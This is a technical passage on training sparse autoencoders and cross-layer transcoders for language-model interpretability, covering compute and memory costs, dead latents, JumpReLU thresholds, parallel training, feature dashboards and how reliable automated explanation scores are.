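| Calculation | Dense operations per token | Operations with $k$ active latents |
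|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | $2FD$ | $2FD$ |
| Decoder, forward | $2FD$ | $2kD$ |
| Gradient of the decoder weights | $2FD$ | $2kD$ |
| Gradient of the latents | $2FD$ | $2kD$ |
| Gradient of the encoder weights | $2FD$ | $2kD$ |
| Gradient of $b_{\text{pre}}$ | $2FD$ | almost none |

The encoder's forward pass still takes a lot of compute because the code has to calculate all $F$ scores to find the largest. After that, the code can skip the weights of inactive latents because their values and gradients are zero. To compute the gradient of $b_{\text{pre}}$, Gao and colleagues sum the pre-activation gradients over the batch before multiplying by the encoder matrix, so they multiply once per batch instead of once per token.

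With 131,072 latents, a width of 768 and $k = 32$, the dense step takes 1.2 billion operations per token and the sparse step 0.2 billion. The saving can't exceed a factor of six, however small $k$ is, and it is smaller for a whole project if the language model also has to run. In the example with 32,000 latents per layer, perfect sparse kernels would cut the total by a factor of about 2.5.

The scores also take a lot of memory. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments. With 16 million latents, that makes about 2 trillion scores, or 4 TB in a 16-bit format. They split the latents 512 ways, which leaves about 8 GB of scores on each GPU.

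### Preventing dead latents

A latent that never activates gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can stay inactive for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

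Gao and colleagues used two countermeasures. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially reads the same direction that it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the error left by the normal reconstruction, the dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512 of them) produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of it, and the total loss becomes

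$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

The auxiliary loss gives dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the live ones miss. It adds only about 10% to the compute because the encoder has already calculated the dead latents' scores. In the SAE with 16 million latents, 7% were dead. At large scale the loss very occasionally became NaN, so the code sets it to zero in those cases.

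### Training a threshold in JumpReLU

TopK activates the same number of latents on every token, although some tokens probably need more than others. With Gemma Scope's JumpReLU the number can vary, because each latent keeps its score $z$ whenever $z$ exceeds its threshold $\theta$ and is zero otherwise. The loss adds a penalty on the number of active latents:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

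The threshold $\theta$ is hard to learn. A small change in $\theta$ usually doesn't change the output, but when $\theta$ rises past $z$, the output drops abruptly from $z$ to 0. The true derivative with respect to $\theta$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training with it would never move $\theta$.

A straight-through estimator leaves the forward pass unchanged and substitutes an artificial derivative in the backward pass. It spreads the jump over a window of width $\varepsilon$, called the bandwidth:

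$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} \approx -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert f \rVert_0}{\partial \theta} \approx -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{if } |z - \theta| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The penalty and the reconstruction error contribute to the gradient of $\theta$ only when $z$ is inside the window. For example, suppose $\theta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.0006$, and a token has $z = 0.0502$. The penalty contributes $-0.0006 / 0.001 = -0.6$. If $r$ is the remaining error along the latent's decoder vector, the reconstruction error contributes $(-2r)(-50) = 100r$. The sum is negative when $r$ is below 0.006, so gradient descent raises the threshold. The threshold therefore rises until the latent activates only where it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty.

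Lieberum and colleagues found that a large bandwidth gives stable but biased estimates and a worse reconstruction. With a very small bandwidth, too few tokens fall inside the window for the thresholds to train, and the SAE isn't sparse. They chose 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

The right bandwidth depends on that scale. *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's recipe, which scales activations to an average length of $\sqrt{D}$ and uses a bandwidth of 2. At a width of 3,584, that is roughly 0.03 on Gemma Scope's scale. Using a bandwidth of 2 in Gemma Scope's code would make the window wider than almost any score.

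Anthropic's recipe also lets the artificial gradient reach all the parameters, not only the thresholds. To prevent dead latents, it adds a very small penalty on every inactive latent. This gives all of them a gradient, so the encoder's weight gradient is no longer sparse. The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recommends the recipe to people who have given up on the original method, and notes that the SAELens library now supports it. According to the post, most practitioners use BatchTopK, which is easier to train. BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

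### Splitting the batch or the latents

Training a large SAE requires several processors. Each processor can hold a full copy of the SAE and process part of the batch, but the processors then have to add up their gradients, which contain one number for every weight. Alternatively, each processor can hold some of the latents and process the whole batch, so the processors only have to add up their parts of the reconstruction.

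For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the amounts of data are very different:

| | Numbers to add up in each step | Activations each of 8 chips must load |
|---|---|---|
| Split the batch | 940 million gradients | 7 MiB |
| Split the latents | 15 million reconstructed values | 56 MiB |

Lieberum and colleagues split the latents for all but their smallest SAEs. Their 45-millisecond step for an SAE of this size ran on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at a reported utilisation of 50.8%. The operation count is consistent with that utilisation. Six dense products for 4,096 tokens take about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations. Completing them in 45 milliseconds requires 64 trillion operations per second on each chip, roughly half its peak.

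An SAE with 16,384 latents needs an eighth of the arithmetic, so its training step would take about 6 milliseconds. Splitting the latents across chips would still require sending the whole batch to every chip, and loading the data already took longer than the step for these SAEs, so the team split the batch instead. They recommend splitting it only enough to make loading slightly faster than the step.

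### Cross-layer transcoders

Because a latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to several layers, it needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and each later one. With $L$ layers and $F$ latents per layer, the number of weights is

$$\Big(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\Big) F D$$

The first term counts the encoders and the second the decoders. Here are two CLTs that researchers have trained:

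| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 36 |
| Latents per layer | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Encoder matrices | 16 | 36 |
| Decoder matrices | 136 | 666 |
| Weights in the CLT | 20 billion | 94 billion |
| Weights with a separate transcoder per layer | 4 billion | 10 billion |

Both CLTs are more than ten times as large as the model they imitate, and the optimiser adds to the memory needed. In an August 2025 post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that 16-bit weights work well but that the two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser usually have to stay in fp32. For the Llama CLT, the weights then take 41 GB and the averages 163 GB. The post also recommends stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are not always lost. Training without momentum removes one of the averages. Lindsey and colleagues were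 still evaluating this for CLTs, but Lieberum and colleagues had already set Adam's momentum to zero for Gemma Scope.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a variant of Gao and colleagues' sparse kernels. With a fixed total number of active latents, doubling the number of layers doubles the number of decoder vectors each latent uses, so the arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to $L$ instead of $L^2$. The number of weights still grows with $L^2$, so the team split the decoder across many devices and barely split the batch. Even so, they trained full CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, for all five model sizes, but only on four layers of each model.

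They also initialized the multi-layer models from SAEs and transcoders already trained on single layers. Joining the single-layer models produced many duplicates, because the same concept often has a latent in several layers. To reduce the duplication, they selected latents layer by layer, from first to last. After selecting each latent, they excluded the later-layer latents whose encoder vectors were most similar to its decoder vector. The combined model initially had too many active latents, so they lowered the target L0 gradually over 50,000 steps.

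McDougall and colleagues report that initializing a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) from trained single-layer models shortens training, because single-layer models are faster to train and easier to run in parallel. The CLT's decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values, which the team interprets as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations. It could also mean that training was too short to move the vectors far. Comparing this CLT with one trained from random weights would help settle which explanation is right.

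### When sparse decoding is faster

In the first steps of training a JumpReLU CLT, many latents are active and dense decoding is faster. Draye and colleagues therefore made CLT-Forge monitor L0 and switch to sparse decoding when it falls far enough. The break-even point depends on the ratio of latents to the model's width:

| Latents per layer ÷ width | Active latents at break-even |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 20 |
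| 16 | about 50 |
| 32 | about 100 |

At a ratio of 32 and a width of 2,048, each layer has 65,536 latents. Sparse decoding with 100 active latents does hundreds of times less arithmetic than dense decoding, yet takes just as long. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a dense kernel loads a decoder vector once and uses it for many tokens, while a sparse kernel has to load the vectors for each token separately. Memory speed therefore limits the sparse kernel, and its running time is close to the time needed to read those vectors.

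The choice of kernel matters too. Lindsey and colleagues timed several on about a million tokens, with 128 active latents out of 524,288 and a width of 2,048:

| Kernel | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse, COO format | 8.35 s | – |
| PyTorch `embedding_bag` | 1.87 s | – |
| PyTorch sparse, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
| OpenAI | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
| Meta's xformers | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |

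COO and CSR are two ways to store the positions of the non-zero values. Lindsey and colleagues recommend CSR for most purposes because it is almost as fast as Meta's kernel and easily handles a varying number of active latents.

Draye and colleagues trained the Llama CLT described above on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, splitting the latents across eight H100 GPUs. L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through, so they could use sparse decoding for most of the run. Even with dense decoding throughout, the formula $6PT$ gives $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which eight H100s could finish in under two hours at their peak 16-bit speed. Most of the 17 hours was therefore probably spent on memory access, communication, the optimiser and loading data, so these are worth profiling first when trying to speed up such a run.

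### One TopK across all layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the usual TopK activates the same number of latents in every layer, even though some layers are harder to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token, an average of 10 per layer. It multiplies each latent's score by the combined length of its decoder vectors, so the ranking reflects how much the latent would add to the reconstruction.

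They trained four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B. The error column gives the share of variance that the CLT fails to reconstruct:

| Method | L0 | Error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | – |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Applying TopK across layers gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 latents per token and the last layer fewer than one. The gain over applying TopK separately in each layer was small, and the last nine layers got slightly worse.

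BatchTopK did better during training, with 360 active latents and an error of 27.0%. At inference there may be no large mixed batch to choose from, so BatchTopK needs a fixed threshold for each latent. Zhuo and colleagues estimated these thresholds from the training batches in which each latent was active. Those were the batches where the latent was most strongly active, so the thresholds were too high and too few latents passed them.

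The JumpReLU result is weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found JumpReLU the best choice for CLTs on GPT-2, but difficult to tune. Zhuo and colleagues also found it sensitive to the strength of the penalty, and 41.2% dead latents suggests that better settings might exist. Their target was 360 active latents, but training stalled at 452. They used the penalty from Gemma Scope 2, which for a target $L^\star$ is

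$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

The pressure to switch off another latent is $4\lambda(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L^\star)/L^\star$, which falls to zero when L0 reaches the target $L^\star$. Any benefit from an extra latent therefore keeps L0 above the target. A simple correction would be to set the target below the desired L0.

The fixed number of active latents also makes training easier to distribute. Zhuo and colleagues split the encoder by latents but the decoder by the coordinates of its output. Every GPU receives the list of active latents and computes its own coordinates for all layers. For 8,192 tokens, the GPUs exchange about 3 million active latents instead of adding up 1.2 billion reconstructed values. On 128 GPUs, the step times were:

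| Arrangement | Time per step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder split by latents, dense decoding | 1.025 s | 1.0 |
| New split, dense decoding | 0.552 s | 1.9 |
| New split, sparse decoding with `gather` | 0.436 s | 2.4 |
| New split, sparse decoding with `embedding_bag` | 0.355 s | 2.9 |

About 70% of the time saved comes from the new split alone. Sparse decoding reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 56 according to Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, so memory access must again be the main limit on speed. They did not time sparse decoding with the old split, the combination CLT-Forge uses, so the speedup over existing open-source code may be less than a factor of 2.9. Early steps also take longer than the times in the table, because training starts with 3,600 active latents per token and reaches 360 only after about a quarter of the run.

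### Folding the input scale into the released SAE

Activations can be hundreds of times larger in one layer than in another. To use the same settings for every layer, Lieberum and colleagues divide the activations by a constant $c$, different for each dataset, before training. They then build $c$ into the released SAE's parameters so that users don't need to know it.

During training, leaving out any bias before the encoder, the SAE computes

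$$f = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta\Big(W_{\text{enc}}\frac{x}{c} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x} = c\,(W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}})$$

Multiplying both the score and the threshold by a positive number multiplies the output of JumpReLU by the same number:

$$c\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{c\theta}(cz)$$

With $g = cf$, this gives

$$g = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{c\theta}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + c\,b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,g + c\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

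The released SAE therefore has the same weight matrices, but with both biases and the threshold multiplied by $c$. Its latents are $c$ times as large as in training, which matters when comparing them with training logs or reusing a steering strength. Gemma Scope also subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the scaled activation before encoding, so its released encoder bias is $c\,(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}} b_{\text{dec}})$.

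Suppose $c = 100$, and three latents all have $b_{\text{enc}} = -0.04$ and $\theta = 0.05$. Their encoder vectors have dot products of 12, 6 and 1 with the raw activation. Depending on the mistake, a user gets:

| Set-up | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly folded | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing folded, raw activations | 11.96 | 5.96 | 0.96 |
| Folded, but the user also divides by $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
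| Biases folded, threshold not | 8 | 2 | 0 |

If nothing is folded, almost every latent with a positive dot product is active, so L0 can reach tens of thousands instead of about 100. If the user divides by $c$ again, hardly any latents are active and the reconstruction is nearly the same for every token. An unfolded threshold is harder to notice because the strongest latents still have the correct values. Comparing L0 on ordinary text with the published value should reveal all three mistakes.

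Whoever releases an SAE can compare the two forms directly, in fp64 so that rounding doesn't push a score across its threshold:

```python
def jump(z, theta):
    return z * (z > theta)

f = jump((x / c - b_dec) @ W_enc.T + b_enc, theta)
x_train = c * (f @ W_dec.T + b_dec)

b_enc_new = c * (b_enc - W_enc @ b_dec)
g = jump(x @ W_enc.T + b_enc_new, c * theta)
x_release = g @ W_dec.T + c * b_dec

assert torch.allclose(g, c * f)
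assert torch.allclose(x_release, x_train)
```

If training divides a transcoder's inputs by $c_{\text{in}}$ and its outputs by a different constant $c_{\text{out}}$, its decoder matrix must also be multiplied by $c_{\text{out}}/c_{\text{in}}$. In a CLT with separate constants for each layer, each decoder matrix has its own ratio. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this rescaling by using the same constant for their transcoders' inputs and outputs.

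Conerly and colleagues also divide each decoder vector by its length, so that the released vectors all have length 1, and multiply the latent's encoder weights and bias by that length. Their list of changes omits the threshold, but a JumpReLU threshold has to be multiplied by the same length, or the set of active latents will change.

### What to monitor during training

| Measure | Calculation | Problem it can reveal |
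|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of active latents per token | Wrong scale or threshold, badly tuned penalty |
| Variance unexplained | Squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean | Poor reconstruction |
| Loss increase | The language model's loss with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, minus its normal loss | Errors that affect predictions |
| Dead latents | Share of latents not active in the last 10 million tokens | Wasted latents |
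| Over-frequent latents | Share of latents active on more than 10% of tokens | Latents that may not have a specific meaning |

For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking these separately for each layer. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT with 10 latents in every layer, the variance unexplained averaged 27.6%, but it was 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Lindsey and colleagues also prefer tracking a running average of how often each latent is active over recording when it was last active, because a falling average gives an earlier warning.

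The number of latents counted as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. A latent that activates independently on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of appearing dead after 10 million tokens, although nothing is wrong with it. At the other extreme, the two most frequent latents in Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 small were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens and mostly tracked the position in the text. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at such latents, and an aggressive version of it removed every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

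Low reconstruction error alone is a poor goal. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Reconstruction error also weights all directions equally. If 99% of the variance lies in a direction that later layers ignore, an SAE can leave only 1% of the variance unexplained while missing everything the model uses. In Gemma Scope, SAEs for the residual stream and for MLP outputs had roughly similar shares of unexplained variance, but the residual-stream SAEs increased the language model's loss more.

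A common score can also make the loss increase look smaller than it is, because it compares the increase with the one caused by setting the activation to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, but 2.18 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The score is then $(12.0 - 2.18)/(12.0 - 2.0) = 98.2\%$, although an increase of 0.18 is large for a language model. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents also scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. It makes sense to report the increase itself.

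For circuit tracing, a better measure is the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through latents without passing through error terms. Lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean a higher replacement score. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, JumpReLU had the highest reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score, 0.589, probably because it had more active latents. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to preserve the model's predictions. This reduced the KL divergence from the original predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 and barely changed reconstruction error, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

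None of these measures shows whether a latent has a single meaning. Gao and colleagues looked at random activations of latents in their GPT-4 SAE and judged that a large fraction were not yet specific enough to one concept.

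## Finding top-activating examples and building feature dashboards

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers read text that activates it. They usually do this on a dashboard, a page with examples and statistics for one latent. Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for many open SAEs and lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia released its code and 4 TB of datasets in March 2025. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), which generates data in Neuronpedia's format, began as a copy of the pages that Bricken and colleagues published for their SAEs.

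### One latent on Neuronpedia

A dashboard typically has five parts:

| Part | Content | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | Passages with the active tokens highlighted | Largest activations in a corpus |
| Histogram | Distribution of the non-zero activations | Number of activations in each range |
| Density | How often the latent is active | Active tokens divided by all tokens |
| Promoted tokens | Tokens whose logits the latent raises or lowers most | Decoder vector times unembedding matrix |
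| Explanation | A short description | A language model reads some of the other parts |

Latent 20156 belongs to a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents, which reads the residual stream at layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia built the latent's dashboard from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.003%, so the dashboard's evidence about when it is active comes from only about 94 tokens.

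The usual score for a promoted token $t$ is

$$s_t = (d \odot \gamma) \cdot u_t$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder vector, $\gamma$ is the scale of the model's final normalisation and $u_t$ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. For latent 20156, the ten highest scores all belong to forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with a maximum of 2.17. The lowest score is −0.36.

This score measures only the latent's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers. The word after "dashboard" is rarely "dashboard" again, so the list probably doesn't show what the model will output next. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which may explain why a latent that detects a word also appears to promote it.

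Scores are hard to compare between SAEs. Neuronpedia gives a top score of only 0.12 for a Llama-3.1-8B SAE latent that also responds to dashboards. One reason is that decoder vectors can differ in length. *SAEDashboard*'s example code sets their length to 1 before it calculates anything. Checking whether the tokens fit the explanation is more useful than comparing scores. Neuronpedia describes another latent as responding to "phrases related to website features and user engagement", but its promoted tokens include "IRT", "797" and "ureau", which hardly support that description.

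Latent 20156 has two explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard", while GPT-4o mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". Neuronpedia lets users run their own text through the model, so testing a sentence about a car's dashboard would help decide between them. Explanations can differ much more, even when the same model writes them. For one latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE, Neuronpedia lists both "science/tech" and "bleed" from the same model.

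### Finding the top 20 in one pass

With 131,072 latents and 10 million tokens, there are 1.3 trillion activations. The storage required depends on which of them the code keeps:

| What the code keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation in fp32 | 10⁷ × 131,072 × 4 bytes | 5.2 TB |
| Active latents only, with an L0 of 100 | 10⁷ × 100 × 8 bytes | 8 GB |
| The 20 largest activations of each latent | 131,072 × 20 × 12 bytes | 31 MB |

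Each entry in the second row takes 4 bytes for the latent's number and 4 for its activation. Each entry in the third row takes 4 bytes for the activation and 8 for its location, which consists of a text number and a position.

The code processes the corpus in batches and keeps a list of the 20 largest activations for each latent, so it never needs the full table. After each batch, it adds the new activations to the list and drops all but the 20 largest. For example, if the list held only three values, 9.1, 7.4 and 6.0, new activations of 8.2 and 5.5 would change it to 9.1, 8.2 and 7.4. The result is exact because an activation that drops out of the list can never return to it.

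```python
top = torch.zeros(F, 20, device="cuda")
text = torch.full((F, 20), -1, dtype=torch.int32, device="cuda")
place = text.clone()
active = torch.zeros(F, dtype=torch.long, device="cuda")

for numbers, x, keep in batches:      # text numbers, activations, mask
    f = sae.encode(x)                              # (texts, tokens, F)
    f = f.masked_fill(~keep[..., None], 0)
    active += (f > 0).sum((0, 1))                  # for the density
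    best, where = f.max(dim=1)                     # one example per text
    top, i = torch.cat([top, best.T], dim=1).topk(20, dim=1)
    text = torch.cat([text, numbers.expand(F, -1)], dim=1).gather(1, i)
    place = torch.cat([place, where.T.int()], dim=1).gather(1, i)
```

The mask `keep` leaves out padding and special tokens, so it has to be separate from the attention mask.

If a latent is active in only three texts, the other 17 places in its top 20 contain zeros, and `topk` may pair those zeros with real locations. The dashboard would then show 17 passages on which the latent was never active, so the display code has to drop entries with an activation of zero.

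The code looks up the text for each location only when it builds the page, so the corpus must have the same contents and order as when the locations were saved. If someone reshuffles the dataset, the locations point to unrelated passages and nothing raises an error. Recomputing a few stored activations from the displayed text would reveal the mismatch.

Each batch still briefly needs a dense array, which takes 2.1 GB in fp32 for 4,096 tokens and 131,072 latents. *SAEDashboard* saves memory by processing a few latents at a time. Its examples use 64, which means 2,048 rounds for an SAE of this size. The language model's activations should be saved, since running the model again in every round would be very slow. The activations for the 3.1 million tokens behind latent 20156's dashboard take up about 23 GB in a 16-bit format.

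### Splitting the latents between workers

CLT-Forge applies the same method to cross-layer transcoders. Its transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B has more than a million latents across the model's 16 layers. As Draye and colleagues describe it, each worker keeps some of the encoder vectors on its GPU, applies them to a stream of about 10 million tokens and updates the top examples on the GPU. In the same pass, it summarises each latent's top tokens and passages and can write the prompts for a model that generates explanations. Each worker stores its results in its own database, and the library merges the databases at the end, which has less overhead than writing millions of small files.

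This split suits JumpReLU, because whether a latent is active depends only on its own score and threshold. With TopK, a worker needs the scores from the other workers to determine whether one of its latents is among the $k$ largest. If each worker applied TopK to its own latents, too many would be active and the density would be wrong.

### Choices that affect the examples

The corpus limits what a dashboard can show. Latent 20156 comes from a chat model, but its dashboard uses the Pile, which contains mostly ordinary documents. A latent that responds to requests the model should refuse might have hardly any examples there. Rare latents also need a large corpus. A latent active on one token in a million would be active on about three tokens in this dashboard's corpus.

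Context length also affects what a dashboard shows. The page for latent 20156 lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the SAE, but the dashboard's prompts have only 128. A latent that detects a phrase repeated from 500 tokens earlier can't activate in a 128-token prompt. First tokens, where activations are often unusual, also make up a larger share of the data when prompts are short. If a latent is active only on the first token of every prompt, its density is 0.8% with 128-token prompts and 0.1% with 1,024-token prompts, unless the code masks that position.

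Repeated text can fill a feature's whole list of top examples. If a software licence appears in 20 files, all the top examples may be the same sentence. Removing duplicate files doesn't solve this, because the same licence can appear in files that otherwise differ. It is safer to keep the top 100 examples, which takes 157 MB instead of 31 MB, and then drop those whose surrounding tokens match an earlier example.

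A single long article about dashboards could also supply every example. The code above prevents this by taking one example per text. Bricken and colleagues used only ten tokens from each text in their 100-million-token corpus. Their pages show four tokens on either side of the selected token, which is compact but can omit the text that explains the activation if it lies further back.

### Looking below the maximum

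Top-activating examples show only what a latent responds to most strongly, and it may respond to other things when it is weakly active. One latent in Bricken and colleagues' study responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with only 25% when it was barely active. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to each latent's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each interval.

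Sampling by interval takes a second pass because the maximum isn't known until the end of the corpus. A random sample of active tokens takes only one, because the code can give every active token a random number and keep the tokens with the 20 largest numbers, using the same merging step as above. Most of the sample may be weak activations, so the dashboard should show it next to the top examples, not instead of them.

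One member of the same group rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activations. On a scale with a maximum of 14, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. This is good evidence that SAEs help, although the test covered only 162 latents and neurons from a model with one layer.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The problem with top examples is older than SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could appear to represent one simple concept when it represented something much more complicated.

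Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons as well as single neurons. They attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that common text datasets cover. A researcher who takes top examples from a single dataset can therefore find a convincing explanation with no sign that it is incomplete.

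SAE latents may be less prone to this than BERT's neurons, but you can easily test for it by building a second dashboard from a different corpus. If the top examples from the Pile and from a set of chat transcripts suggest different explanations, neither explanation is complete.

### Scoring an explanation on new text

Researchers can test an explanation of a latent by using it to predict the latent's activations on text that wasn't used to write the explanation. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 49 examples for each latent and asked for an explanation. In a separate conversation, they gave Claude only the explanation and had it predict the activations in 60 new examples. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

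Later methods usually replace this with a yes-or-no question, which is cheaper. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues showed a language model sequences on which a latent was active and others on which it wasn't, and asked it for an explanation. They then gave a model this explanation with a shuffled list of sequences and asked which ones would activate the latent. The benchmark SAEBench uses a similar test. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives its score as

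$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

which is the share of the $M$ sequences that the model classifies correctly.

McDougall and colleagues found that frequently active latents were slightly less interpretable, while wider or less sparse SAEs scored about the same as others. The result for frequent latents is plausible, but the test might contribute to it. If a latent has an independent 1% chance of activating on each token, about 28% of 128-token sequences don't activate it, but almost all 1,024-token sequences do. At the longer length, the inactive examples would be rare and perhaps unusual texts.

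An explanation that is too broad can also score high accuracy on a balanced test. Suppose a model using the explanation for latent 20156 correctly classifies 98% of active sequences and 98% of inactive ones. At most 94 of the dashboard's 24,576 prompts activate the latent. On the full set, the model would flag at most 92 of these, along with about 490 prompts that don't activate the latent, so fewer than one in six of its positive answers would be correct.

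Harder negative examples help with this. Bricken and colleagues' test included 20 examples in which a latent's top token appeared in a different context. An explanation that mentions only "the" would fail on those examples if the latent responds to "the" in texts about machine learning.

### High scores from random transformers

Even a correct explanation of a latent may reveal little about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

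| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | A new random vector for each token occurrence | Trained |

One study trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, using both trained and random versions of language models, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the explanations and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the explanation. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and all three random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest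 models.

Latents from a random model can score well because a random network still gives every occurrence of a token a similar vector. An SAE can therefore find latents that respond to single tokens, and their activations are easy to predict. For example, one latent at layer 20 of a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The control removes this similarity between vectors, and the scores fall sharply.

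Heap and colleagues measured how much a latent depends on single tokens with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it didn't, and it was generally lower. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a good score. This makes entropy a useful addition to a dashboard, and it requires only the token numbers of the top examples.

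Bricken and colleagues had already seen a version of this in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, trained an SAE on it and found that automated explanations of the latents had a higher median score than those for the trained model. The shuffled model had more latents that responded to a single token. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, so comparing the two groups separately reveals much of the difference between the models that is missing from the overall score.

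Heap and colleagues' evidence shows that an average score can't establish that latents reflect learned computation. Running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the model gives a baseline for the score. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and their evidence wouldn't support that.

### How much a score depends on the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent gets the same score when the pipeline changes. They scored about 250 latents per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents:

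$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score. These are the results for detection, the test that asks which sequences activate the latent:

| What changes | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 |
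| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

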